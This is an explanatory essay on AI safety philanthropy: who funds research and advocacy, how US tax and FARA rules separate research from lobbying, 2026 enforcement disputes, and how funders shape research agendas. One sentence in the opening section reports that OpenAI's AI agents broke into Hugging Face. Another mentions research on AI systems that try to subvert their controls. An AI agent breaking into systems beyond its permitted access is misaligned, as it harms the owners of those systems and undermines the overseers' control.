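# Whether funding AI safety research is politically less consequential than funding advocacy

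## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test what AI models can do, study how they behave and look for ways to keep them under control, while governance researchers study the rules and institutions that might restrain the companies building those models. Advocacy is any organised effort to win or block a particular policy, whether by public campaigning, lobbying or election spending. Private donors fund both research and advocacy, and they often treat research grants as less politically consequential than lobbying.

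The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two recommended grants of nearly equal size from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype: $548,000 for METR, a laboratory that tests AI models, and $516,000 for Encode AI, an advocacy group that has campaigned for AI safety bills in California. However, $428,000 of METR's grant was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too, so the amounts are less comparable than they look. Both grants were for general support, so each organisation could decide how to spend the money.

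Both grants can have political effects, though most people would probably call only the Encode grant political. Encode wants particular bills to pass, and its opponents want them to fail. METR produces measurements, which other people can put to political use. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises helping to investigate, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. A legislator drafting a bill on AI agents could rely on their findings even if no one from METR lobbied for it.

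Donors and their critics both act on the intuition that funding research is politically less consequential than funding advocacy. A donor who wants to stay out of politics may choose research grants. A critic who wants to measure the political influence of AI safety funding may count only lobbying budgets. US tax law also treats the two differently, limiting what charities spend on lobbying but not on most research. If research influences governments as much as lobbying does, the donor is still affecting politics and the critic's count leaves out most of the relevant money.

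### What "consequence" means

Political consequence is the difference an activity makes to what governments decide. "Difference" is the important word. If a bill would have passed anyway, the group that lobbied for it changed nothing, however hard it worked. Four things determine how large a consequence is:

- Size: how far the decision departs from the one the government would otherwise have made. Replacing a reporting rule with a ban is a large change, and moving a deadline by three months is a small one.
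- Reach: how many decisions, and how many governments, the activity affects.
- Speed: how soon the effect arrives after the money does.
- Durability: how long the effect lasts, for instance whether it survives an election or an attempt at repeal.

Grants can rank differently on speed, size, reach and durability. Suppose Encode helps to pass a bill in one state within a year, and a new legislature removes its main provisions two years later. Over the same period, five governments adopt METR's way of measuring models, but none of them changes a rule until the end of the decade. Encode's grant has the faster effect, while METR's has the wider and perhaps more durable one. Which effect is larger depends on what the five governments eventually do. The claim that research is less consequential can therefore be true on one measure and false on another, and there is no agreed way to weigh the four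 against each other.

The definition also counts political effects that run against the funder's aims. If a lobbying campaign provokes a backlash that defeats the bill it was funded to support, it has still had a political consequence.

Political visibility is different from political consequence. Lobbying is comparatively easy to see because there is a bill with a number, a date for the vote and, in many places, a public register of lobbyists, but even a loud campaign can achieve nothing. An obscure technical paper can end up in a regulation, though the path from a study to a law is harder to trace because it may run through a dozen readers who never cite the study.

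The visibility of funding sometimes affects its political consequences. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because the source of a group's funding affects its standing. A right-of-centre group does better with recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy does better with European ones. The essay is an appeal for more donors, so Coefficient had a reason to stress this. The claim is still plausible, and it suggests that an advocate's influence may depend more on who is paying than a laboratory's does.

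Legitimacy, or whether private donors ought to have such influence at all, is another separate question. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks philanthropy is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, where the ethical argument is strong but half the population might not vote for it (interviewed in Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Some readers will find that reassuring and others alarming, but neither reaction affects how much the money changes. An honest published study that changes the minds of twenty governments is legitimate, and far more consequential than a bribe for a minor building permit.

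### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The growth seems to have surprised the funder. In March, its CEO, Berger, had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

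The biggest grants that Coefficient names went to research. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their controls, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

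The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is newer to the field. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it is AI safety research in the sense used above. The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, including medicine and jobs.

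Tallinn's giving is smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round came to $34.33 million, about 86% of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, and the fund estimates between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. Companies and governments also contribute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) describes OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created.

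Only rough figures exist for the field as a whole. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for eleven funders that total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The individual entries are unreliable. The bulletin lists Coefficient at $400 million for 2025, well above the funder's own figure of $351 million, and it reaches $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy in 2026 by doubling a half-year figure. A tripling in one year is probably about right, since Coefficient's own figures also show one.

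More money may follow. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Berger told Smith that if both Anthropic and OpenAI list, and the owners of the new wealth spend a tenth of the assets annually, it could add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes. TNW observed that the budget for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' value.

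The work that AI safety funders pay for does not divide neatly into research and advocacy. In its 2025 essay, Coefficient Giving sorts its grants under three aims. The first is visibility, which means knowing what AI systems can do. It funded Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI models, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology, and it reports that national AI safety institutes have adopted such tests. The second is safeguards, which includes Redwood's technical work and think-tank studies of how to build enforcement mechanisms into AI chips. The third is capacity, which includes scholarships, courses and training programmes, some of whose graduates now work in government. All of this counts as research or education, but much of it also reaches government officials.

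Other funders support research and advocacy together. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, for example, gave $11.1 million in its first nine months to 18 organisations working on research, engineering, fieldbuilding, communications and advocacy.

### Charities, foundations and 501(c)(4)s

American tax law is meant to keep them apart, partly by sorting organisations into types. These types matter here because most of those named above are American or give to American groups.

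A 501(c)(3) charity pays no tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Universities and most research laboratories are charities of this kind.

A private foundation is also a charity, but its money usually comes from one person, family or company, and it faces tighter rules. It generally owes tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and the tax is heavy enough that foundations avoid such spending.

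A 501(c)(4) organisation, or "social welfare" group, may lobby for its cause without limit, but donors generally cannot deduct what they give.

Groups that want to do both kinds of work often set up a charity and a sibling 501(c)(4), as with the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Tallinn's 2025 round listed the two separately, with $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the action fund. An individual donor like Tallinn can fund either, but a private foundation has a much stronger reason to prefer the charity, whichever it thinks is more important. A large research budget in the totals above may therefore partly reflect the tax code, and not only a judgement about what works.

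### An early survey of the routes

The people who built this funding system were thinking about political influence before they put much money into AI. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, Karnofsky (2013) asked what a donor can pay for to affect policy. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later ran Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell offshoot called GiveWell Labs and is now called Coefficient Giving. The post is about policy in general, does not discuss AI, and predates the organisation's first AI safety grants by about two years.

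Karnofsky's list of ways to influence policy with money deliberately goes beyond what a 501(c)(3) may do. It runs from the most direct, paying for election campaigns, to the least direct, paying for studies. Between these he places lobbying, grassroots organising, lawsuits, efforts to influence the media, and long-term support for networks of like-minded people, such as the Federalist Society among conservative lawyers. He thought the link between money and policy was often indirect, slow and complicated, and "perhaps most powerful when it fits this description".

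His argument depends mainly on two examples. One is lobbying, which he believed people misread as a trade of donations for votes. Lobbyists often work with politicians who already agree with them, and supply them with expertise, analysis and arguments. (He used "lobbying" to include attempts to influence regulators as well as legislators, which is broader than its meaning in tax law.) If that is right, a fair amount of lobbying consists of giving research to people who want it.

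The other example is the American health care reform of 2010. Karnofsky quoted an essay that traced the law to decades of preparation, in which advocacy groups and think tanks worked out a plan and foundations paid for meetings where hostile interest groups looked for common ground. A workable policy existed by the time presidential candidates needed one.

Karnofsky's survey compares direct routes to policy influence with indirect ones, so it doesn't show that research matters more than advocacy. The Federalist Society is slow and indirect, but it isn't a research organization, and advocacy groups share the credit in the health care story. Karnofsky was lukewarm about academic research in particular, judging its connection to policy less direct than that of think-tank work. The survey is also, as he said, a rough list drawn from some books and conversations. It has no measurements, and its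 main historical case is a success, which leaves out plans that think tanks developed for decades but no candidate adopted.

Karnofsky also explained why a donor might avoid funding politics directly. Causes with active, intelligent opponents are less predictable, and a donor involved in a political fight can easily come to believe in the wrong side. He had still grown more willing to fund politics, because the side with the better case sometimes has no money or organisation. His example was farm subsidies, which benefit a well-organised industry at the expense of a scattered public.

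### Four possible answers

One answer is that funding research is less consequential than funding advocacy. In a survey of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that technical and policy research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations, and that adoption takes sustained advocacy. Dickens is writing about risk, but the same reasoning applies to political consequence, because a report doesn't change any decisions if no official acts on it.

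The opposite answer is that research matters more because it comes first. Someone has to establish that a danger exists, name it and work out what a rule against it would look like. Political scientists call influence over which problems and options decision-makers consider "agenda-setting". Lobbyists who arrive later choose among options that other people have drawn up.

Research and advocacy may also be inseparable. A single think-tank paper can report findings and recommend a law, and the same expert can write it, brief a committee on it and later take a job with the regulator. On this view, the opening comparison between METR and Encode shows only a difference in what their work is called.

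Alternatively, research and advocacy may affect politics in different ways but matter equally. Research changes what officials believe, and advocacy changes what they are willing to do about it. To be useful, a law requiring safety tests for AI models needs both a test that works and a majority that will vote for the law. Even so, the next half-million dollars could do far more if it funds whichever is missing.

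## Where does the law separate research from lobbying?

Since 1934, an American charity has risked losing its tax exemption if lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of its activities. Congress wrote much stricter rules for private foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, largely because of the Ford Foundation, then the biggest in the country.

The Ford Foundation had upset members of Congress with several of its grants. In 1967 it gave money to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, which used some of it to register black voters shortly before the city elected Carl Stokes as its first black mayor. It also paid for an experiment in neighbourhood control of schools in New York, which ended in a bitter teachers' strike. After the murder of Robert Kennedy in 1968, it gave travel and study grants to eight of his former aides.

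None of these grants paid for lobbying. They worried Congress because untaxed private money seemed to be affecting elections and city government. "Political influence" is hard to define in a statute, so Congress instead taxed particular kinds of spending, including voter registration drives, grants to individuals, and attempts to influence legislation. The tax on a foundation's lobbying is now 20% of the amount spent, plus a further 100% if the foundation doesn't correct the expenditure. The 1969 Act exempted "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", so foundations could keep funding studies that legislators read.

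Public charities, which draw their money from many donors or from government, stayed under the older rule, and nobody was sure how much lobbying was "substantial". According to the IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), Congress knew the penalty was severe and had heard the complaint that vague standards allowed "subjective and selective enforcement". So in 1976 it offered public charities an optional spending test in place of the old rule. A charity that chooses the test may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it devotes to its mission. The percentage then falls in steps to 5%, and the total cannot exceed $1 million. Grassroots lobbying may take up at most a quarter of the allowance. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that normally spends more than one and a half times its limit loses its exemption.

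The $1 million ceiling has not risen since 1976, and it restricts large organisations most. A charity that spends $35 million a year, about what Coefficient Giving will pay Redwood Research annually, is limited to spending less than 3% of its budget on lobbying.

### The two tests

A spending limit needs a definition of lobbying, and the IRS took fourteen years to settle one. Its 1986 draft drew more than 10,000 written comments. It loosened the definition in 1988, and fewer than 100 comments followed. The IRS called the final version of the grassroots test "very lenient" and acknowledged that the statute would have permitted a broader one. A later administration could therefore try to tighten the definition without going back to Congress. (The 10,000 comments were not themselves lobbying under the definition that resulted, because the IRS is not a legislature.)

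Treasury Regulation 56.4911-2, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR), defines lobbying for private foundations and for public charities that have chosen the spending test. Other public charities still have only the "substantial part" rule to go by.

Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff, or another official who may help to formulate the legislation. It must meet two conditions:

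- It refers to specific legislation.
- It reflects a view on that legislation.

If the official works outside the legislature, the main purpose of the communication must also be to influence legislation.

A communication to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it meets a third condition, which is that it encourages its readers to act on the legislation. A charity can do this by telling readers to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's address or telephone number, or supplying a petition or postcard. The regulation classes all of these as "direct" encouragement. A charity can also meet the condition less directly, by naming legislators who oppose its view, are undecided, represent the reader or sit on the committee handling the bill.

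Under the third condition, a charity can tell the public that a bill is excellent and that the legislature should enact it without this counting as lobbying, so long as it doesn't prompt readers to act. However, the IRS presumes that paid mass-media advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill are lobbying, even without a call to action.

"Legislation" means action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or the voters in a referendum. It includes Senate votes on treaties and on the president's nominees, but not the decisions of executive, judicial or administrative bodies. A charity that urges a federal agency to tighten or drop a rule is therefore not lobbying for tax purposes. The regulation gives the example of a charity that wants a new park. The charity can ask the park authority to buy the land without lobbying, even though the authority will have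 to ask the legislature for money, but giving the authority a draft budget to submit to the legislature generally counts as lobbying. The exclusion of agency and executive decisions matters for AI because presidents and agencies have made much of American AI policy through executive orders and export controls on chips.

### "Full and fair exposition"

A communication can meet every condition for lobbying and still fall within the exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. Despite the word "nonpartisan", the research may take a side, but the regulation requires "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. Unsupported opinion does not qualify, and the charity may not distribute the work only to people interested in one side.

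The IRS explains the standard with a series of examples about pesticides. One organisation's report covers the advantages, disadvantages and economic costs of using pesticides, controlling them and developing alternatives. It qualifies for the exception even though it concludes that the disadvantages are greater and that legislators should act promptly. Another organisation's "fact sheet" on several pending bills does not qualify, because it cites experiments that support its conclusion and omits those that contradict it. A third organisation makes a balanced pair of television programmes, one for restricting pesticides and one against, but loses the exception because it broadcasts the first at eight on a Thursday evening and the second at seven on a Sunday morning.

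The standard could be harder to apply to a study of AI risk than to a study of pesticides, because researchers can count crop yields and illnesses, while many disputes about AI concern events that have not happened. A study that reports both failed and successful attempts to reproduce a hazard seems fair by analogy with the fact sheet. It is much less clear how much space a fair study should give to experts who think the whole danger is remote.

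### One study in five versions

Suppose a public charity tests an AI model and finds that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a water-treatment plant. A bill pending in the Senate would require developers to test for this ability before releasing a model. The charity can choose how to write up its finding and whether to publish it, send it to senators' offices, or do both.

| What the study contains | Published for general readers | Sent to senators |
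|---|---|---|
| The hazard, with no mention of any bill or proposal | Not lobbying | Not lobbying |
| A one-sided case for the bill | Not lobbying | Direct lobbying |
| A one-sided case for the bill, naming undecided senators | Grassroots lobbying | Direct lobbying |
| A full and fair account that endorses the bill and names undecided senators | Not lobbying | Not lobbying |
| The same full and fair account, plus "write to them" | Grassroots lobbying | Direct lobbying |

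A one-sided case for the bill counts as lobbying when it is sent to legislators, but under the grassroots test, a version published for the public counts only if it includes a call to action. Naming the undecided senators qualifies as a call to action.

A full and fair study falls within the exception, whoever receives it, unless it directly urges readers to contact legislators. In Example 8 of the eCFR text, an organisation studies "pesticide X", finds it extremely harmful, endorses a Senate bill to ban it and names undecided members of the committee. The study meets all three conditions for grassroots lobbying, but it is not lobbying because it is fair and does not directly tell readers to contact anyone. Example 9 adds one sentence to the same study, urging readers to write to the undecided members, and the exception no longer applies. When the IRS was drafting the rules, several commenters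 asked it to allow a direct appeal that was incidental to an otherwise nonpartisan study, but it refused.

### When someone uses the study later

The IRS wrote a later-use rule to stop charities from getting round these tests by publishing a study first and adding the appeal to readers afterwards. The rule covers material that takes a view on specific legislation without directly urging readers to act. If someone later distributes the material with a direct call to action, the cost of preparing it becomes grassroots lobbying, unless the charity prepared it primarily for a purpose other than lobbying.

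The rule covers only money paid in the six months before the first lobbying use. In the regulation's example, a charity pays $1,000 for a report in January and another $500 in February, and first sends it out with a call to action on 1 August. Six months before that date is 1 February, so only the $500 counts.

A charity can also protect itself by distributing the study widely before the campaign, or during it, without the appeal. The regulation describes a $5,000 report on illegal drugs that a charity writes mainly for a lobbying campaign. If the charity merely keeps copies at its office and then mails the report to 10,000 people with a request to contact their legislators, the $5,000 counts as lobbying. If it first sends the report to universities and newspapers and advertises it in a newsletter, only the later copying and mailing and the accompanying letter count. The charity wanted the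 report for the same reason in both cases, but the IRS will treat its primary purpose as different. (A one-sided report needs more. The charity must distribute it at least as widely without the appeal as with it.)

If an unrelated group uses the study in its own campaign, the study's costs don't count as lobbying by the charity that wrote it unless there is clear and convincing evidence that the two cooperated. The rule doesn't cover research that mentions no legislation. If a laboratory published a measurement of what AI models can do, none of its costs would become lobbying, even if a dozen campaigns printed the measurement on their leaflets. The law similarly treats a private wiring code that several states later wrote into law.

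### What a foundation may pay for

A private foundation can support a public charity that lobbies, even though the foundation's own lobbying is taxed. Regulation 53.4945-2, *Propaganda influencing legislation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), sets different conditions for general support and project grants.

The rule is simpler for general support grants. The foundation must not earmark the money for lobbying, meaning it can have no written or oral agreement that the charity will use it that way. If the charity still spends the grant on lobbying, the foundation owes no tax on it.

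For a project grant, the foundation must also keep its contribution within the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. The regulation's figures would fit a study of AI hazards as well as anything else:

| Project budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research, publication and other non-lobbying work | $180,000 |
| Lobbying for a related bill | $20,000 |
| Total | $200,000 |

A foundation that gives $150,000 owes no tax, because the grant is below the $180,000 limit. One that gives the full $200,000 has made a taxable payment of $20,000 and owes $4,000 at the present rate. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two unconnected foundations could give $100,000 each and together fund the whole project, including the lobbying, without either owing tax.

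Foundations may rely on a charity's own budget unless they have reason to doubt it. In the regulation's example, a charity plans a three-year project costing $100,000 a year and forecasts that $50,000 a year will go to lobbying. A foundation pays a first instalment of $40,000, then learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying. The first instalment is not taxable, because the foundation reasonably believed the forecast. If the foundation pays another $40,000 and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second instalment is taxable and the other $10,000 is not.

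These rules make it hard to say what a foundation's research grant has paid for. If a charity had already set aside $180,000 for research, a foundation's $150,000 research grant could free most of that money for lobbying, up to the charity's lobbying limit. The foundation's accounts would correctly show a research grant, even though the extra activity would be lobbying.

### Other ways to draw the line

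The European Union's Transparency Register, which lists organisations that try to influence EU institutions, has no equivalent of the American exception. The 2021 agreement that governs it covers commissioning and carrying out research when the aim is to influence policy or legislation. Think tanks and academic institutions have their own categories in the register. Registration requires disclosure but does not limit spending, so the EU can define the covered activities broadly. A Brussels institute that publishes a fair study in order to change the EU's AI rules is carrying out a registrable activity, whereas an American charity could publish an equally fair study of a bill in Congress without recording any lobbying.

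In February 2016 the British government announced a clause that would have stopped recipients of government grants from using the money to influence Parliament, ministers or political parties. The clause was aimed at charities that lobbied with public funds, but it was written to cover influence in general. It would therefore also have applied to publicly funded scientists who told ministers what their results implied, which the government seems not to have intended, since it wanted such advice from researchers. After scientists protested, the government promised to exempt research grants and then suspended the clause before it took effect. The standards that replaced it in December banned paid lobbying but allowed grantees to give evidence to select committees and answer consultations.

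The US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign "principal" to register with the Justice Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, someone can become an agent by representing a foreign principal's interests before any agency or official of the US government. FARA therefore covers work aimed at the executive branch, unlike the tax rules on lobbying. It exempts people engaged "only" in genuine academic or scientific pursuits. However, the Justice Department's regulations deny this exemption to anyone engaged in "political activities", which include efforts to change US policy by persuading officials or the public, according to ICNL (2026), a centre for the study of non-profit law. The department was already applying this limit to non-profits in 2022,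 according to Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022).

In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that studies AI policy, under this law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists his grounds: the centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, commented on proposals from federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and, he alleged, lobbied lawmakers and officials. According to Cruz's letter, which the committee published, the conference was about evaluations of AI models and thresholds for risk. A conference on such a general subject would probably not count as lobbying under the tax regulation, and comments to agencies would not either, but Cruz cited both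 as political activities that required registration.

Cruz's letter was an accusation, not a finding that the centre had broken the law. The legal boundary may also change. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is considering a final rule that would widen the exemptions companies and law firms rely on.

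### The enforcement disputes of 2026

During 2026 Republicans in Congress repeatedly asked the government to act against politically active charities, but few of their complaints were about the lobbying tests. In April the chairmen of two House committees urged the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Their complaint concerned the ban on taking part in election campaigns (House Ways and Means Committee, *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations*, 2026). In June the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues to Investigate Violations of Political Lobbying Restrictions* (2026) announced a demand for documents from the Democracy Defenders Fund, a charity critical of the Trump administration. Despite the title, the committee wanted to know whether the charity had advanced its donors' private financial interests.

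Some of the demands were about AI. Jason Smith, who chairs the Ways and Means Committee, said that Chinese money was behind American protests against data centres and called on the Treasury to remove the tax exemptions of the groups involved, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. Nina Olson of the Center for Taxpayer Rights told NOTUS that to do this, the IRS would probably have to designate such a group as a terrorist organisation, or allege that one supported it. In a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026) in July, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups involved in AI policy. They asked whether any organisation engaged in "lobbying or public advocacy" on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA. The letter concentrates on groups it links to China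 and doesn't name any AI safety research organisation, but the question is broad enough to include foreign-funded think tanks that publish on export controls.

Democrats objected that the administration was choosing its targets by their politics. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning audits and revocations against a list of left-leaning organisations, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell, two House Democrats, replied in a letter published by Rep. Doggett's office (2026) that section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president, the Treasury secretary or their staffs to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. They also quoted Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned against applying "an ideological line" to tax exemptions. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee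 (2026) the next day, senators noted that Republicans had made the same argument in 2013, when the IRS was accused of mistreating conservative applicants.

The evidence for political targeting has grown since then. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from November that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the administration's crackdown on left-wing groups. The Times could not identify the subjects, so the public cannot tell whether the investigations involve lobbying. Changes of party control have also affected earlier inquiries. ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* records that a House committee began investigating four environmental groups under FARA in 2018 and stopped when Democrats took over the committee in 2019.

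Congress adopted the 1976 test partly to reduce selective enforcement, and its dollar limit helps a charity accused of excessive lobbying, but it is little use against accusations about foreign money or private benefit. Even an unsuccessful investigation can be costly, and Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026) reports that advocates for the sector warn the scrutiny will deter legitimate work. A donor who chooses research over advocacy to reduce legal risk is relying on officials to apply the rules as written.

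### Influence that is not lobbying

The tax rules classify a communication by its content, its audience and whether it urges people to act, not by its effect. In one example in the eCFR text, an organisation spends three weeks running advertisements that call a state bill to ban gun ownership outrageous but do not ask anyone to contact a legislator. A committee vote is due five days after the last advertisement, but public pressure from the campaign becomes so strong that the bill is withdrawn first. Because no vote takes place, the special rule for advertisements doesn't apply, and none of the campaign counts as lobbying. A letter to a legislator opposing the same bill would normally count in full, even if the legislator threw it away unread.

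The exception may favour the more influential research, because the same fairness that exempts a study from the definition of lobbying may also make it more likely to change a vote. An undecided senator has more reason to trust a study that reports the contrary experiments and still endorses the bill than a fact sheet that leaves them out.

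## How does a funder's choice of research shape the questions politicians ask?

An undecided senator can only weigh studies that somebody has paid for. If donors have funded ten studies of whether AI models help people make weapons and none of how data centres affect electricity bills, the senator will find it easier to ask about weapons. A funder can influence the senator this way without producing a false result or taking a view on any bill.

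The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of how questions reach politicians. It draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work up possible solutions. The political stream covers elections, changes of administration and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, perhaps after a disaster or an election, and the backers of a proposal can attach it to a problem that politicians want to solve. Most windows close quickly, so it helps to have the proposal ready.

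A research funder can pay for measurements that reveal a problem or for the design of a rule that might solve it, but neither can create a public mood. Kingdon found that academics and other specialists had more effect on the alternatives officials chose among than on which subjects got their attention. He attributed the choice of subjects mostly to presidents, members of Congress and other visible figures. This weakens the argument that research matters more because it comes first. For example, a president may decide to act on AI after a week of alarming headlines, and specialists' papers then affect which action the president takes.

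A subject can also reach the agenda without leading to a law, which Signé (2026) treats as a separate puzzle in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. And Kingdon's framework describes routes to influence better than it measures them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but judged that only 334 applied it. They accept the criticism that scholars use its terms without agreeing on their meaning.

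### Keeping questions off the agenda

Kingdon was mostly interested in how subjects get attention, while Bachrach and Baratz (1963) were interested in the subjects that don't. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, they argued that political scientists who study only the decisions a government makes will miss "nondecision-making", in which powerful people confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures.

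Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana steel cities is the classic example. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found little sign that US Steel had fought the law. Local leaders seem to have expected its opposition and avoided the subject.

Researchers who think a large funder dislikes a question may propose a different one, so the funder never has to refuse anything. Bachrach and Baratz would call this power only if the researcher disagreed with the funder and gave way for fear of a penalty, such as losing a grant. A researcher who never cared about the question would not meet that definition, although the list of published papers would look the same.

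Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions had never become analytically useful, partly because it did not separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The objection applies to AI safety funding too. A gap in the research might mean that a funder suppressed a question, or only that it had other priorities, and finding out which would require internal documents or interviews. Another donor can also fill the gap, though this is less reassuring in a field where Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other funders.

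### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

A funder can choose only the question researchers study, or it can also try to influence the result. Most of the evidence on both practices concerns industries with products to sell.

The standard source on how funders influence research results is a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, last updated in 2017. They pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 studies with other funding reported that a treatment worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

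Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Some of the bias probably enters earlier, when the sponsor decides what to compare its drug with. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues found that 90% of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another favoured the sponsor's drug, even though the drugs can't all be better than each other. A company can get this result without falsifying data by testing its drug against an unsuitable dose of a rival's, so the choice of question sometimes largely determines the answer.

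In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors influence research agendas. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and found that companies favoured work on things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed firms steering whole fields towards topics that suited their legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers. This was a scoping review and did not calculate an overall effect, so it has no equivalent of the Cochrane figure of 1.27. It shows that sponsors affect agendas in several industries, but not how much governments changed their decisions as a result.

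Cristin Kearns and colleagues reported in 2015 on the 1960s papers of an American sugar trade group, which influenced government research without needing anyone to falsify a result. The group could not plausibly deny that sugar rots teeth, so it paid for research into enzymes that break up plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. When the federal dental institute called for research proposals in 1971, it incorporated 78% of a submission from the industry. The call largely omitted research that might have led to advice to eat less sugar.

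The Cochrane figure may not apply to a foundation worried about AI, which has no product to sell, unlike a drug or sugar company. But the foundation may still have a stake in the results, because it can be committed to a theory and its staff may want their past grants to look wise.

### Teachers and malaria

Two cases involving the Gates Foundation are more like AI safety funding, because the funder was a charity with a theory about how to do good.

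Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange studied how the Gates and Broad Foundations affected American debates about teacher quality. They interviewed foundation insiders and analysed testimony to Congress. Witnesses from foundation-funded groups tended to support the same policies, notably judging teachers partly by their pupils' test results. One insider told them that people at the foundation largely knew what a commissioned report would conclude before anyone wrote it.

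The testimony can't show how many people the money persuaded. Foundations pick grantees who already agree with them, so the same witnesses might have given the same evidence without the money, if Congress had heard of them. By 2015, 43 states had adopted the idea and required schools to use pupils' progress in evaluating teachers, but federal grants had also pushed them in that direction. By 2019, the number had fallen to 34.

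The Gates Foundation also paid for an evaluation of its own teacher-effectiveness programme, and its choice of question plainly did not determine the answer. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that the programme, which cost about $575 million from all sources, had largely failed to improve results for students.

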